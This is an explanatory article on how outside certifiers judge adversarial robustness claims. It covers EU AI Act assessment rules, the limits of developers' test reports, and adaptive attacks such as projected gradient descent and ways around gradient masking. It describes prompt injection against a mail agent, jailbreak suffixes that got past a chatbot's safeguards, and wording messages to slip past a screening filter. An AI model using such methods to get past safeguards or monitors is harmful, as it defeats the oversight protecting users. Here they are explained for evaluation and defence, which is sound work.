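# Certifying adversarial robustness from developers' test reports and adaptive attacks

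## Adversarial robustness and the certifier's task

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep behaving acceptably when someone deliberately chooses inputs to break it. Engineers also test models against accidents, such as blurred photographs, worn sensors or customers unlike the people in the training data. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) classes these as tests of non-adversarial robustness. The distinction matters because attackers, unlike accidents, search for weak spots and try again after a failure. The models considered here are image classifiers, which label pictures; language models, which write text; and agents, which are language models that can also act through software, for instance by sending mail or running code.

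Suppose a company sells an agent that reads a customer's incoming mail, drafts answers and sends them. Before release, its staff try 1,000 times to make the agent leak private correspondence, and 8 attempts succeed. On the first page of its test report, the company writes that "attacks succeed less than 1% of the time". It then asks an outside body, the certifier, to confirm in writing that the agent withstands attack. The certifier has the report and must decide what, if anything, it can sign.

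### What the developer's figures refer to

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model makes a mistake. For example, changes to the pixels of a stop sign photograph, too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as the answer to a forbidden request presented as fiction. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model handles for somebody else. For example, a stranger's e-mail tells an agent to forward the user's inbox, and the agent does so. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, so a developer can do well against one and badly against the other. Because the mail company's 1,000 attempts were all prompt injections, its report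 provides no evidence about jailbreaks.

A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and about what the attacker may change. For the mail agent, it might assume that the attacker wants the customer's correspondence, does not know the agent's hidden instructions, controls the text of one incoming message at a time, and can send a hundred messages. For an image classifier, it is often a limit on how much the attacker may change the pixels. A defence is any change to the model or the system around it that is intended to make attacks fail, such as adding a second model that screens incoming mail for planted instructions.

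Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. For a classifier $f$, test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a set $B$ of allowed changes (including no change at all), it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in B}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an input counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly, but for 300 of those 900 at least one allowed change makes the label wrong, its robust accuracy is 60%.

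Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *PROSAC* that the worst change often can't be computed exactly, so most attacks search for a bad one step by step, with the number and size of the steps set by hand. If a search stops too early, some photographs are counted as correct even though a better search would have found changes that make the model misclassify them. A test report therefore gives accuracy under the attacks that were run, and the true robust accuracy on the same photographs is at most that figure.

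Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which a given attack achieved its goal, and the two denominators can give very different results. Suppose the company's staff made 100 attempts on each of ten test mailboxes, and the 8 successes fell in 8 different mailboxes. The success rate is 0.8% per attempt but 80% per mailbox. Both figures are correct, but a customer should care about the second if an attacker can keep sending them emails.

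How thoroughly the certifier can check such figures depends on its access. With black-box access it can send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access it can also inspect and compute with the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal states. Owotogbe and colleagues add outside-the-box access, or more plainly documentation access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's internal evaluation results. A certifier who holds only the company's report has limited documentation access and cannot send the agent any messages. The same terms also describe attackers, which causes some confusion. Feng and colleagues use "white-box attack" to mean an attack by someone with full access to the model. The certifier's access may differ from the access the attacker is assumed to have.

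### Proof, test and audit

"Certify" means two things in this field, and people slide between them.

In the technical literature, certifying a model means proving something about its outputs. A certificate for one photograph guarantees that no change within the allowed limit will alter the label, even a change found by a future attack. Researchers get such guarantees by tracking whole sets of inputs through the network, bounding how sharply its output can change, or combining its answers on many randomly disturbed copies of the input.

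In commerce and law, certification is done by a third party. The certifier signs an attestation, a statement that the evidence supports a particular claim. This does not require a mathematical proof, and the attestation's value depends on how well the certifier examined the evidence. That evidence may include a mathematical certificate, but the certifier would still have to check whether the proof covers the model on sale and the changes that a real attacker can make.

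In *PROSAC*, Feng and colleagues call a model $(\alpha,\zeta)$-safe when it passes a statistical test that has at most probability $\zeta$ of passing a model whose risk under attack exceeds $\alpha$. Risk here is the expected share of inputs that the model gets right before the attack and wrong after it. With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\zeta$ at 5%, the test would pass a model whose true risk is above 10% at most 5% of the time. The guarantee covers every setting of the attack in a finite list fixed beforehand, but it holds only for one named attack with a fixed budget for changing the input. The paper offers such guarantees as a way to satisfy regulatory requirements. A regulator who saw "provably safe" on a certificate could understandably mistake this for a guarantee against attacks in general.

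Owotogbe and colleagues draw a second distinction, between a test and an audit, and most of the certifier's work depends on it. A robustness test changes a system's input or surroundings in chosen ways and records whether the system still behaves acceptably. A robustness audit judges whether test observations, together with logs, documents and any other available evidence, are enough to support a stated claim. The mail company ran a test. If the certifier reran the same 1,000 attempts and again counted 8 successes, it would have confirmed the company's result but would not yet have done an audit.

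An audit also needs a definite claim to judge. Owotogbe and colleagues require a robustness claim to identify the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions under which it will do so, and the criterion for passing. In their example, an image classifier must keep a specified minimum accuracy when the test images carry random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test is no evidence that the classifier stays accurate in fog. "Attacks succeed less than 1% of the time" leaves nearly all of this unspecified. A certifier could work with the following claim, which is false on the company's own figures: this version of the agent, with its mail filter switched on, discloses correspondence in no more than 5% of mailboxes when an attacker who does not know its hidden instructions may send each mailbox 100 messages.

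Two of the difficulties that Owotogbe and colleagues collect from earlier research apply directly to agents. Failures can come from several components interacting, so a test of the language model alone may miss failures that occur once the model can send email. Test results also go out of date when the developer changes the model or the customer connects it to something new, because they describe the earlier system.

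Owotogbe and colleagues list 44 requirements that an audit framework should support. They drew most of them from 74 academic works and asked 128 practitioners to rate them; 81.20% of the ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. That is decent evidence that people in the field find the list sensible. The ratings don't show whether an audit that follows the list would catch a bad robustness claim, and the team has not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

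### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, to be robust. Under Article 15 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page), the provider, roughly the developer that puts the system on the market, must design it to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain that level throughout the system's life. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

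Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate. It also does not require testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test with knowledge of how it works. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare robustness figures. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis as input to the standards and measurement methods still to come.

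The word "robustness" in the Act can also mislead technical readers, because Article 15 uses it mainly in connection with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, and requires the provider's technical solutions to include measures against them "where appropriate". The same paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs. That wording seems to fit prompt injection well but jailbreaks less well, since the jailbreaker may be a paying customer authorised to use the system.

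Because of this placement, the formal evidence on adversarial examples may, for some products, be a declaration that the manufacturer made under a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which governs the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the declaration of conformity under that law covers them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this rule, already in the Cyber Resilience Act, to the AI Act.

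Article 43 sets out who judges compliance. The table combines the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the amendments and dates in the Omnibus. A "notified body" is an outside assessor that a member state has designated. "Harmonised standards" are European technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Article 15 applies from |
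|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Provider or notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under listed EU product law, such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever assesses the product under that law; where it lets manufacturers opt out of outside assessment by applying standards, they must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

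In the middle row, if the mail company adapted its agent to sort job applications, it would both write the test report and judge whether the report suffices. The Commission can later bring these systems under outside assessment, but it must weigh how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist. A substantial modification of a system that has already been assessed triggers a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

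The Omnibus recently delayed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months from 2 August 2026, the previous date given by National Law Review. It sets the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 15 without mentioning the part that contains Article 43, but a conformity assessment has little to check until the requirements apply. Most systems already on the market at the new dates will be exempt until their designs change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

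The European Union cites late standards in its recitals as one reason for the delay. Standards matter a great deal for robustness because the law sets no threshold and prescribes no attack, so they are the obvious place to specify either. They also affect who assesses a system. The provider of a biometric system must go to a notified body while no harmonised standard or common specification exists, but may assess itself once one exists and the provider has applied it in full. Internationally, the ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and its second part covers formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof rather than trials of attacks.

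In the meantime, guidance can be thin. The checklist on the *Article 15* page of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". The mail company could truthfully tick yes. That would establish that a test took place, but an auditor would still have to evaluate the test.

### The White House accord

The most prominent recent commitment in the United States is voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside assessor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

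The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that, under the third commitment, the company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A control can operate as intended and still fail against someone who has studied it. The mail agent's filter may screen every message, log every decision and raise every alarm its designers planned, while an attacker who knows what it looks for words a message to get past it. An assessor could fulfil the commitment as worded without attacking the model. The four commitments set no robustness threshold and do not mention adaptive attacks, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* article notes that the accord neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a single testing methodology. The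 companies have agreed to meet and work out standards and best practices among themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, called the accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also welcomes it, but objects that it leaves open who is qualified to carry out the outside assessments, what independence requires, and how assessors should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may assess. Her objection still holds up, because anyone can check it against the published commitments. In one of her examples, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a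 favourable report, which customers then take for an endorsement of the whole system.

European law is much more specific. Article 31 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its assessors may not take part directly in designing, developing or marketing high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could conflict with their judgement. The body must also have staff with experience of the relevant type of AI. These rules would disqualify the evaluator who helped to design the controls under review, another of Desai's examples. They would not apply to the company that assesses its own hiring agent, because the Act does not involve a notified body in that case.

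## The argument from passed tests to robustness

A developer attacks its own model, few or none of the attacks succeed, and it concludes that the model is robust. Even a well-qualified and independent certifier has to judge whether that conclusion follows, which depends on what "robust" means and on several assumptions that a test report can easily leave unstated.

### Robust error

Robust accuracy, as defined above, is a count over one particular set of test inputs. A claim about a product also concerns inputs that the model has not met yet, so the formal version averages over the whole population they come from. For a classifier $f$, inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a population $D$, and a set $B$ of allowed changes, robust error is

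$$R_B(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, here the average over the population. Robust error is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn input has some allowed change that defeats the classifier, and robust accuracy over the population is one minus that probability. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version in which some mistakes can count more than others.

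The formula takes the worst case over changes to an input but only the average over inputs. It therefore describes an attacker who gets a random photograph and may alter it. An attack is easier for someone who can also choose the photograph.

A real attack $a$ picks one change, $a(x,y)$, from $B$ for each input. One change can't do more harm than the worst change, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+a(x,y))\neq y\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]=R_B(f).$$

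Every attack thus gives a lower bound on robust error, so reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, apart from sampling error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing. Accuracy on a random sample of ordinary inputs is as likely to be too high as too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. Accuracy under attack errs on the high side, and testing more inputs doesn't help if the attack is poor at finding errors. One image classifier that they retested kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its developers had used, but 0% under a better one.

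### An attack that random testing misses

A classifier might take two inputs, $a$ and $b$, compute the score $3a-2b+0.5$, and answer "yes" when the score is positive. At $(1,1)$ the score is 1.5, so it answers "yes", which we assume is correct. The threat model lets an attacker move each input by up to 0.35 in either direction, so the attacker can reach any point in a square with sides of 0.7 centered on $(1,1)$.

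Lowering $a$ and raising $b$ both reduce the score, so the worst point is the corner $(0.65,\,1.35)$. The score there is $1.95-2.7+0.5=-0.25$, which flips the answer to "no". Anyone who knows the formula can find this attack on the first try.

A tester who picks changes at random will probably need many more. If $u$ is the distance of $a$ above 0.65 and $v$ the distance of $b$ below 1.35, the score is $-0.25+3u+2v$, which is negative only where $3u+2v<0.25$. That region is a small triangle in the corner with an area of about 0.0052, while the whole square has an area of 0.49. So only about 1.06% of random changes flip the answer, and the chance that 100 random trials all miss is

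$$(1-0.0106)^{100}\approx 34\%.$$

About one in three honest testers would see all their attacks fail against a classifier that is trivial to defeat.

Random search does much worse as the number of inputs grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with equal-sized weights, the worst change moves the score about 96 times as far as a typical random change within the same limit, because most random pushes cancel out. Carlini and colleagues make a related point about rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

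### The developer's five premises

To get from "our attacks failed" to "the system is robust", the developer needs all of the following:

1. The system tested is the system deployed.
2. The changes tested cover those that the claim is about.
3. The search would have found a failure had there been one.
4. The test cases are numerous and representative enough.
5. The report is complete and true.

If any one of these five is false, a system that fails can still do well on the tests. The mail company from the earlier example could go wrong in most of these ways.

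A developer might test its agent with the mail filter on, then ship it with the filter off because customers complained about delays. Its report would accurately describe the version it tested, but customers couldn't buy that version. Carlini and colleagues similarly ask researchers to make sure the model they release is the one they evaluated.

Or suppose the company ships exactly what it tested and claims that the agent withstands hostile mail, but its staff planted instructions only in the body of messages. The tests don't cover an attacker who hides instructions in an attachment.

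In the two-input classifier example, the only flaw is in the search. If the claim covers only the input $(1,1)$ and moves of up to 0.35, the tester has the right system, the right changes and the only relevant case, and reports honestly. The tester still gets a clean result a third of the time.

The argument can also fail because of which cases the company chose to test. Say the company searches ten mailboxes so well that it would find any message that makes the agent leak from them, but all ten belong to English-speaking staff, and the agent leaks from mailboxes where most of the mail is in Polish. Ten is a realistic number, since Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often put together as few as 10 to 50 test cases.

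The company might also do all the testing properly, see 90 successes in a second series of 1,000 attempts, and leave that series out of the report.

Zhou and colleagues start from the same asymmetry: finding a failure proves that a system isn't robust, but passing a targeted set of tests doesn't certify that it is. They show that if the tester's strategy is sure to find a failing group of inputs whenever one exists, given enough tests, then passing becomes equivalent to robustness as the testing budget grows without limit. This condition on the strategy is the mathematical form of the premise about the search. The certifier has to establish it separately, because a clean result doesn't show whether the tester was strong or weak.

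Their theorem also covers less than a buyer worried about attackers would want. They define a failure as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of the population and on which average performance falls below a threshold. A message that an attacker carefully composes may make up a negligible share of ordinary mail, so an agent could be robust by this definition and still leak when that message arrives.

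### When the tested changes are narrower than the claim

Researchers studying image classifiers have mostly limited the size of the change, which they measure with a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any pixel, so a limit on it means no pixel may change by more than a set amount, as with the two inputs above. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, and $\ell_0$ counts the changed pixels. Small-norm testing means testing against changes that are small by one of these measures.

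A developer's claim that a model resists pixel changes of a stated size is fair and precise, and Carlini and colleagues insist that only an attack within the stated limit counts as breaking it. The problem starts when the certifier leaves out the limit and writes only "robust".

Rotation is probably the simplest example. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the classifier got every version right. The digits below come from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, and the photographs from CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories.

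| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 99.31% | 26.02% |
| Digits, trained against small pixel changes | 98.65% | 1.20% |
| Digits, trained against rotations and shifts | 99.42% | 97.88% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 92.62% | 2.80% |
| Photographs, trained against small pixel changes | 80.21% | 6.02% |
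| Photographs, trained against rotations and shifts | 91.00% | 71.15% |

Training against pixel changes made the digit classifier far worse than having no defence, and it barely helped the photograph classifier. The pixel limit excludes these attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one under any of these norms. The results also show that developers can make classifiers more robust to rotations once they include rotations in the threat model.

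But widening the threat model isn't enough if the search method stays the same. Engstrom and colleagues also attacked the ordinary photograph classifier with the method usually used for pixel changes, which follows the slope of the model's error step by step. The classifier kept 62.69% accuracy under that attack, nearly 60 percentage points more than when they tried all the combinations.

Other attackers alter a small part of the image as much as they like. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printable sticker, optimising it over many images, positions and angles so that it would work in new scenes. A classifier labelled a photographed banana "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay on the table next to it. The sticker worked only partly on a phone app it wasn't designed for, and only when it filled much of the picture.

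*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack that put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier gave the label the attackers wanted in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. This result for a classifier doesn't automatically carry over to a car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test in which these attacks did not fool the best detectors of the time, which have to locate a sign in a scene. The same paper proposes putting a sticker on the camera so that the attacker never has to touch the sign, and a test limited to altered signs would miss this attack.

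Gilmer and colleagues took a digit classifier that had become something of a benchmark and tested it on changes it had not been trained to resist. Its developers had trained it to resist pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and despite many attempts nobody had broken it within that limit. When the team altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit plainly legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the image also caused errors, after a median of 6 tries and without access to the model's weights. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) made a broader comparison in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and found that the defences they tested gave little protection against kinds of attack absent from training.

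The gap between test and claim can be even wider for language models. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 known jailbreaks on its chatbot, and the chatbot refuses every one. The claim that it "resists jailbreaks" covers anything a user can type, and a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different twenty-word messages. Nearly all are nonsense, but nonsense can work. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an example in which a machine-generated string of apparent gibberish, added to a forbidden request, helped get past ChatGPT's safeguards. Few people writing a list of tests by hand would think of such a string.

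A pixel limit defines a set of changes that a tester can search, whereas a list of prompts doesn't define which variations to test. If the chatbot refuses one listed prompt, that is only weak evidence that it would refuse the same request in other words, in another language or spread over several messages. The evidence is weaker still if the developer used the list in training. The developer could limit its claim to the 1,000 prompts, which is honest but not much use to a buyer, or it could search free text for new attacks.

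### Are small changes a sensible minimum?

People who defend small-norm testing mostly accept that real attackers won't keep to the limit. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers as well. Part of the argument is simple logic. If every change in a set $B$ also belongs to a larger set $B'$, then

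$$R_B(f)\le R_{B'}(f),$$

because a longer list of options can't make the attacker's best option worse. Failure under small changes therefore carries over to any attacker who can make those changes among others, whereas success doesn't carry over.

Mangal and colleagues go further and treat resistance to small changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. They argue that nobody can write a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" that a proof could use. A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both models at once. A norm is a crude measure of similarity, but it is exact enough to use in a proof. They add that the methods extend to other changes, such as rotation, because the angle can also be limited. They also cite findings that resistance to small pixel changes can improve resistance to other kinds of change. The digit results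 of Engstrom and colleagues are a clear exception to those findings, so a certifier shouldn't rely on that improvement.

The main objection comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who examined what attackers of real systems are free to do. They found no compelling example of a system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
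| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | A face, real or fake, shown to a stolen phone |

Even the altered stop sign, the standard example in the research literature, is a poor model of a real attack. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

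A jailbreaker belongs in the bottom row of the table. The sender of a prompt injection may have to avoid suspicion if the customer reads the mail, but has almost complete freedom if only the agent reads it.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on such inputs make this attack easier. In the table of rotation results, training against small pixel changes raised the photograph classifier's error on unaltered images from 7.38% to 19.79%, so the attacker would find mistakes more than two and a half times as often.

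Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this. In a separate passage, he argues that the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He wants developers to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers will be present. For one defended model in the paper, the defence is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers of the tested kind are present at least 7.1% of the time.

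The objection seems right about what a pass can prove, but the case for a minimum still holds in some settings. The logic above assumes that the attacker can make the small changes. Mangal and colleagues concede that the threat model overstates attackers' power in one respect, by giving them complete control over the model's input. Someone who uploads image files to a website does have that control, so failing a small-norm test is a good reason to refuse the site's classifier a certificate. The same failure is only a warning sign if the attacker is placing stickers at a road junction and can't set individual pixels.

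The size of the limit matters as well. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports attacks that stayed within digit classifiers' own limits, including limits backed by mathematical certificates. The attackers altered images so that the models' labels no longer matched those given by a group of people. A model can be too steady, keeping its old label when the digit has changed for human readers. Mangal and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the correct label never changes within the limit, but on these images it did. A certifier who adopts small changes as a minimum should therefore check, using a sample of images altered up to the limit, that people still read them the same way.

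## Fixed and adaptive attacks

After learning which changes an attacker may make, a certifier must judge how well the developer searched for a harmful one. The quality of the search depends largely on whether the testers took the defence into account.

A fixed attack is an attack, or a set of attack inputs, chosen without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence, with knowledge of how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the developer has completely specified the defence, and that only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the attacker has to take the new version into account.

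So whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence it is used against. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that attackers mostly use the same tools for fixed and adaptive attacks, and that the aim of getting past a specific defence is what makes an attack adaptive. Suppose researchers spend months composing messages that get past one company's mail filter. The messages are an adaptive attack against that filter. If the mail company from the earlier example downloads them and tries them on its own agent, they are a fixed attack, however ingenious. Any list of prompts that once broke another model is also a fixed attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that researchers now commonly test defences for language models with such lists.

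### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that gets larger as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker with white-box access can compute all the entries at once by working backwards through the model from the loss to the pixels.

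Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call projected gradient descent the most popular way to test robustness. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
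4. If a value has left the allowed range, move it back to the edge. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, often hundreds of times, and check whether the label has changed.

When the threat model limits the largest change to any pixel, one round of this is

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign is $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ for each pixel value, so the attack uses the direction of each slope but not its steepness.

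In the earlier two-input example, the classifier's score is $3a-2b+0.5$, and the attack starts at $(1,1)$ and can change each input by at most 0.35 in total. The attacker wants a negative score, so the loss can be the negated score, which has the gradient $(-3,\,2)$. With a step size of 0.2, the first step lowers $a$ and raises $b$ to reach $(0.8,\,1.2)$, where the score is 0.5. The second step would reach $(0.6,\,1.4)$, which is outside the limit, so the projection moves it back to $(0.65,\,1.35)$. The score there is $-0.25$, so the attack succeeds in two steps.

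### A defence that only hides the gradient

Now suppose the developer adds a defence that rounds each input to the nearest 0.05 before computing the score. The tester runs the same attack again.

Rounding gives a constant output except at its jumps. If $a$ rises from 1 to 1.01, it still rounds to 1 and the score stays the same. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is therefore $(0,0)$, and the attack doesn't move. After 1,000 steps it is still at $(1,1)$ with a score of 1.5, and the tester records that the classifier survived. Starting from random points hardly helps, because the attack stays wherever it starts, so each restart is one random guess with about a 1% chance of success.

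But the classifier is as easy to defeat as before. Both 0.65 and 1.35 are multiples of 0.05, so rounding doesn't move the bad corner, which still has a score of $-0.25$. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when computing the score but ignore it when computing the direction. That gives the old gradient, $(-3,\,2)$, and the attack reaches the corner in two steps.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but the harmful inputs still exist. Developers can cause it unintentionally. For example, a developer might add rounding because they believe it erases small adversarial changes, see the standard attack fail, and take this as confirmation.

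### Three sources of masking and their remedies

Athalye and colleagues sort the masking that follows from a defence's design, which they call "obfuscated gradients", into three kinds.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Rounding shatters gradients, as does compressing an image before classifying it, and numerical errors can have the same effect. The remedy is the trick from the rounding example, which Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A model computes its output in a forward pass, and the attacker obtains the gradient in a backward pass. The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but replaces the blocked step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence $g$ cleans an image and returns something close to the original, then the simplest approximation is to treat $g$ as doing nothing:

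$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image. This direction is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The team also tried using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, but this worked much less well or not at all, because the attacker was then optimising against a different model from the one deployed.

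Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for $n$ separate draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and follows the average:

$$\bar g=\frac{\nabla_x L_{r_1}(x,y)+\dots+\nabla_x L_{r_n}(x,y)}{n},$$

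where $L_r$ is the loss when the defence makes the random draw $r$.

Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1, but the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the right sign only about 58% of the time. The average of 100 gradients has a tenth of the noise and the right sign about 98% of the time. Fewer can be enough in practice. Athalye and colleagues found that averaging 10 gradients per step worked against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network.

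Vanishing and exploding gradients often arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Computing the gradient through such a loop multiplies many slopes together. Fifty slopes of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-15}$, and fifty slopes of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million. Gradients this small or this large are useless to an attacker. The attacker can avoid the loop by rewriting the computation. If the loop $g$ "purifies" images, the attacker searches only among images that it leaves unchanged, writing $x=h(z)$ so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$. The attacker can then follow the gradient of $f(h(z))$ with respect to $z$.

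Athalye and colleagues tried this last remedy on a defence that replaced each image with the nearest one a generator network could produce. They found harmful images among the generator's own outputs, which would have defeated a perfect version of the defence. The real version made errors that happened to spoil the attack, so they switched to approximating the backward pass and succeeded 45% of the time. An adaptive attacker may need several attempts, so a certifier shouldn't conclude much from the failure of one clever attack.

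Croce and Hein describe a form of masking that needs no extra component at all. Attackers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Its gradient is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$. If the classifier is so confident that the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1 and the other probabilities as 0, the whole expression is zero. A developer could produce this effect by multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000, which changes no label and makes the classifier no harder to fool. Croce and Hein propose a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so that the multiplication cancels out.

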